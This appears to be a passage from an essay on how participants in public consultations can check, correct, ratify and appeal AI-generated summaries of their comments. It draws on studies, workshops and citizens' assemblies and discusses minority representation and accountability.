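Officials, auditors and judges have to interpret people's comments before comparing them with a summary, and they may misread a comment in the same way as the tool. Even the independent coders in a blind audit can make the same mistake. If a resident writes "my mother takes the 14 to dialysis" as an objection to moving the route, an official and a language model might both file the comment under health, and only the resident can settle what they meant.

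*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) gives this argument some support. It compares the emotions that writers identified in their own posts with the labels that other people and five language models gave the same posts. Measured against the writers' labels, the models' F1 score was 0.40. Human annotators scored 0.32 if they came from the writer's group and 0.28 if they did not. These scores suggest that an official's agreement with a tool is weak evidence of what a writer meant. However, objections to a policy are probably easier to recognise than emotions, and the scores do not show that people and models made the same mistakes.

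The argument matters most for people with unusual views. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues, who found that language models' summaries systematically under-represent minority perspectives and change with the order of the comments. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues more optimistically that AI can preserve minority positions that would otherwise be lost among thousands of contributions. Both may be right, since a model could find more minority points than a hurried official and still give them too little weight.

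Participants can also help auditors find those points. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, then compared how well AI summaries represented those who said yes and those who said no. A department could put a similar question on its consultation form and have coders read extra responses from people who think they are in a minority, so that it would not need to guess in advance which neighbourhood to check.

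Critics' views were represented less well in a real case, Canada's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy. Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI mediated public consultation* measured how close in meaning each of 5,253 responses was to the official summaries. On average, the summaries covered the responses better than random text of the same length, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the language model used to measure it. An earlier version of the paper had found that the summaries did worse than a different random baseline, so the overall result is not robust. In both versions, however, the poorly covered responses were concentrated among sceptics and critics, such as people who distrusted the technology and its oversight. Mahajan also found that summaries could cover the responses better without being longer.

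More than 150 people and organisations had objected to the consultation itself, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, and some later organised a "People's Consultation on AI". Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, points out that the official summary does not mention this controversy. The government published the raw responses, so outsiders can look for omissions, but respondents could have corrected the summary before it came out only if they had seen a draft.

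Participants know what they meant, but on Bovens's definition they are a forum only if somebody is also obliged to answer them and their judgement can lead to consequences. Without these conditions, correcting a summary is closer to proofreading than to holding anyone accountable.

### From human-in-the-loop to democracy-in-the-loop

In *Society-in-the-Loop*, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan argued that one human controller is enough when everybody agrees on what a system should do. A pilot can supervise an autopilot alone, for example, because everyone on board wants to land safely. But when a system affects groups with conflicting interests, society has to decide which values the system should favour and who may be left worse off. Rahwan called this society-in-the-loop, and summed it up as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. Consultation summaries seem to need it, because people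 can reasonably disagree about how much of a summary should go to the views of 200 residents.

In *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) argue that neither human-in-the-loop nor society-in-the-loop is democratic enough. In their view, human-in-the-loop makes one person stand in for everyone affected, and that person often lacks the power to challenge the system's purpose. They criticise society-in-the-loop for assuming that society shares a set of values, and for collecting people's opinions without letting them deliberate.

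The criticism about shared values is a little unfair to Rahwan, whose argument starts from conflicts between groups. The criticism about deliberation is stronger. One of Rahwan's examples is an online survey that had collected over 30 million decisions about how driverless cars should handle moral dilemmas. People who answer such a survey do not hear each other's reasons and cannot question how anyone uses the results.

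Ohren and colleagues propose democracy-in-the-loop, in which the participants replace the single controller. They can see how the organisers set up the tool, dispute its output and ask for changes while using it. The organisers also add "meaningful frictions", deliberate interruptions that make people think before they accept an answer.

The label does not guarantee that participants do the checking. Mariani, Sacco and colleagues (2026) use the idea in *Human-Centered AI for Democracy* to discuss four EU-funded projects. In one, ORBIS, moderators validate all the AI-generated content, which is an ordinary human-in-the-loop arrangement.

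### The Digital Democracy Lab

In autumn 2024, Ohren and colleagues tried out their approach in four workshops called the Digital Democracy Lab. About 70 people took part: roughly 30 in Brussels, mostly from policymaking bodies and civil society, 16 economics students in Kraków, 12 people in Madrid recruited through a charity, and 12 technology and design workers in Dublin. Each group spent two and a half to five hours discussing how the EU could make the effects of AI on jobs fairer.

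To consult a chatbot built on GPT-4, each group had to agree on one prompt. A facilitator typed it in, and the answer appeared on a shared screen. The chatbot drew on 30 sources, divided equally among academic papers, policy documents and journalism. Participants could see the list and choose which sources it used. They also took a quiz that assigned each of them one of eight personas, such as "technology skeptic" or "worker advocate", which influenced how the chatbot framed its answers. Online services usually hide this kind of profiling, but the organisers made it visible so that participants could argue about it.

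The participants did argue, and many thought the personas were crude and polarising. The group in Kraków dismissed government sources, while some people in Madrid were wary of the news media. Because they had to agree on a prompt, people discussed what they wanted to know as well as which policies they favoured. When the answers came back as flat, official-sounding policy papers, participants picked out omissions and contradictions.

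These observations are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the method works. No comparison group used an ordinary chatbot, so the participants might have been just as critical without the added frictions. The researchers relied on field notes and hour-long discussions with facilitators after each workshop, and some of them worked for the organisation that had helped design it. The organisers had also made the chatbot's tone flat to provoke criticism. No formal decision depended on the result, and none of the groups was a mini-public chosen to represent a wider population.

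For consultations, a more basic limit is that participants were judging a chatbot's information about jobs, not its account of their own views. The workshops therefore suggest how organisers might make people more willing to challenge an AI output, but not whether people would notice that a summary had left them out. (The project has since published KT4D's *The Digital Democracy Lab Handbook* (2026) for public servants and facilitators who want to try similar methods.)

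### Tracing each clause to its sources

To find out whether a summary has left them out, participants need a way to look up their own contribution. Wajdi Zaghouani proposes one in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, which describes a design that nobody has yet tested as a whole. It links every clause of a summary to the contributions behind it, as follows:

1. Software splits the summary into short clauses.
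2. A language model scores how closely each clause matches each contribution.
3. The system removes the likely sources of a clause and generates the clause again, to see whether they made a difference.
4. It records any places where participants referred to each other directly.
5. It combines this evidence into a confidence score for each link.

A reader can then ask why a clause is there, and might learn that it probably came from contributions 47 and 92, with a confidence of 0.78. A participant can ask what their own contribution influenced, which is the more important question for finding omissions. Checking the sources of every clause in the transit summary will never turn up an objection that has no clause, but the resident who raised it can look up their comment and see that it led only to "community impact", or to nothing.

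When many people make the same point, the removal test has to remove all their comments together. If 200 residents object to losing a bus, removing one comment will hardly change the summary, so the test could wrongly suggest that none of them had any influence. The system also has to repeat the test to separate a real effect from chance, because a language model may word a clause differently each time it runs.

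Working software already does some of this. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) presents BCause, a tool that links each main position in a discussion to supporting claims and to the transcript passage they came from. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Zaghouani estimates that for 5,000 participants the full process would cost about $80 in computing and take facilitators four hours to review. Privacy is a greater concern, because people may be less candid about sensitive subjects if others can trace a sentence back to them.

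### Correcting a summary in the room

In a mini-public, participants can correct a summary before they go home. The citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette used Dembrane, a tool that runs on a phone in the middle of each table and transcribes the conversation without identifying the speakers. Members could pause it to speak off the record. After each small-group discussion, members and facilitators reviewed the AI's analysis together and corrected any misinterpretations, according to DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026). The groups used the analyses to report back to the whole assembly only after this review.

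A check by participants has advantages over a later check by an official, because the conversation is fresh in everyone's memory and the person who made a point can explain it. Bridge's *An AI assistant for group discussions* (2026) describes a test of Dembrane by a team in Ukraine, which found that the results became more meaningful the more often a group returned to the tool during the discussion. But DemocracyNext does not report how many errors the members in Esch found or missed. One of Dembrane's founders was also there to help, so an ordinary assembly might have more trouble.

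Participants may also accept a summary too easily. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) warns against handing a group an AI summary as "what you said". One practitioner compared this to putting a layer of plastic wrap between people and their own work. The paper also quotes Shutaro Aoyama, who helped develop a tool that interviews people about their views. Aoyama fears that such tools can become "ventriloquism with good UX", where software makes a person's views sound coherent and the person mistakes the result for their own views.

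Experiments on "choice blindness" suggest that this fear is realistic. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey on moral questions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answers. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) ran a similar experiment during a Swedish election and found that people detected no more than 22% of altered answers on political issues.

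These results weaken the claim that people can reliably recognise their own views. The problem is probably smaller for the transit residents, who had written about a bus they used rather than ticked a box on an abstract question. Still, organisers should show people their original words beside the summary, or ask them to write down their main point before they see the summary. Asking how confident they feel might also help. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident in altered answers even when they had not noticed the change.

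### Ratifying the final text

After the corrections, the group can vote on whether to adopt the text. In a 2024 assembly in Deschutes County, Oregon, 30 residents chosen by lottery voted on their final recommendations, according to the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC and DemNext take the first step …* (2024). Zaghouani suggests a longer procedure, in which a random subset of participants reviews the draft, the organisers revise it, and then everyone votes, with a minimum turnout required.

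A vote gives participants real power, because a commissioning body cannot easily present a text as the public's view after the public has rejected it. But a majority can approve a text that leaves out a minority's views, because each person looks for their own point, finds it and votes yes. In the transit case, 9,800 of the 10,000 respondents could do this in good faith. High levels of support, such as the Habermas Machine's statements received, therefore do not prove that a text is fair to everyone.

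Zaghouani's design includes a participant veto, but about 20% of active participants must support it to trigger a reconsideration. The 200 residents would need the support of 1,800 other participants. In Zaghouani's own example, 12 of 200 people in a discussion of urban transport want better access for disabled passengers, and they would need 28 more people to reach the threshold.

These 12 people succeed in a different way. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles, so one of them challenges the clause. The system offers three new wordings, the participant picks one, and the summary changes without a vote. This protects the minority well, but it also lets one person change a text that represents 200 people, so the others should see the new wording before they ratify it.

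It seems best for the majority to decide what the group recommends, and for the people who made a minority objection to decide whether the text states it fairly. If they cannot agree with the others on the wording, the report should include their own version.

### A right of appeal

Challenges need a deadline and somebody who has to answer them. Zaghouani sets a target of four hours for a reply and sends unresolved disputes to a human facilitator. Each participant can make at least three challenges per round, and people from smaller groups get more. Under the proposed formula, a resident whose group makes up 2% of participants could make about five, and someone whose group makes up half could make four. The advantage is small, but one successful challenge is enough for a minority to restore a lost point.

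Most consultations last for weeks, so a department could use a slower version:

1. It publishes the draft summary before writing its advice to the minister, and shows each respondent their own comment beside the parts of the summary that it influenced.
2. Respondents have three weeks to report that the summary has misrepresented their point or left it out.
3. A named official, who did not work on the analysis, replies within ten working days, either with new wording or with reasons for refusing.
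4. The minister receives any refused challenges along with the summary.

Respondents can question the named official, and a bad reply can have consequences because refusals go to the minister. An appeal before the decision would also keep the residents from discovering the problem a year later, long after the usual time limit for judicial review.

This procedure would have a good chance of saving the dropped objection. Suppose each of the 200 residents has only a 1% chance of looking at the draft, noticing the omission and reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If each has a 5% chance, a report is almost certain. For a point that only 20 people made, the chance of a report is 18% at the lower rate and 64% at the higher. Participants' checks are therefore a useful addition to a blind audit, but they can miss very rare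 points.

### Who has time to object

The residents may not act independently. If the department publishes its draft only in formal English, most of an immigrant neighbourhood could be unable to check it, and the chance of a challenge would be far lower than calculated. Someone who works two jobs is also less likely to read a draft summary than a retired planner or a paid campaigner. Zaghouani warns that people with more time, digital skills or experience of institutions could dominate the challenges as well as the original discussion.

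A limit on challenges does little about this, since it restrains people who object often but does not help those who never object. Organisers of a mini-public can set aside time for checking during the session, when members are already present and may be paid. A department could translate the draft and ask local associations to go through it with residents. The department should also judge each challenge on its merits, not by how many people submit it. Otherwise, a campaign group could use AI to generate thousands of complaints and make its own point more prominent in the summary.

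Checks by participants leave out the people who never took part. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a post by a consultation specialist, welcomes tools that let participants challenge the AI's interpretation, but points out that analysing a group's views more accurately does not make the group more representative. If nobody from the neighbourhood had replied to the consultation, corrections and appeals would not have revealed the effect on its buses, and the department would have had to find that out for itself.

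### Whether checking moves the blame

A department that invites people to check a summary may later use the invitation against them. When the residents complain about their bus, it could reply that they had three weeks to object and did not. The residents would then be in much the same position as the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones, who took the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

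The reply would be unfair when judged by the same conditions that apply to officials. Each resident knows what they meant, but not what the other 9,999 people wrote, so they cannot judge the summary as a whole. They have no control over the tool, the list of themes or the final wording. Unlike the official, they have not accepted a job that includes checking.

A group that votes for a text takes on some responsibility for what the text recommends, but its members have not vouched for the software or for how well the text represents people who were outvoted or absent. The commissioning body chose the tool and the procedure, so it should still have to explain any errors in them.

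Participants' checks should therefore come after the official's review and not replace it. Otherwise, a department could save money by giving people a rough draft and leaving them to find the mistakes. The department also shouldn't treat silence as consent. If 10,000 people receive a draft summary and nobody challenges it, the department can report that it received no challenges, but not that 10,000 people approved the summary.
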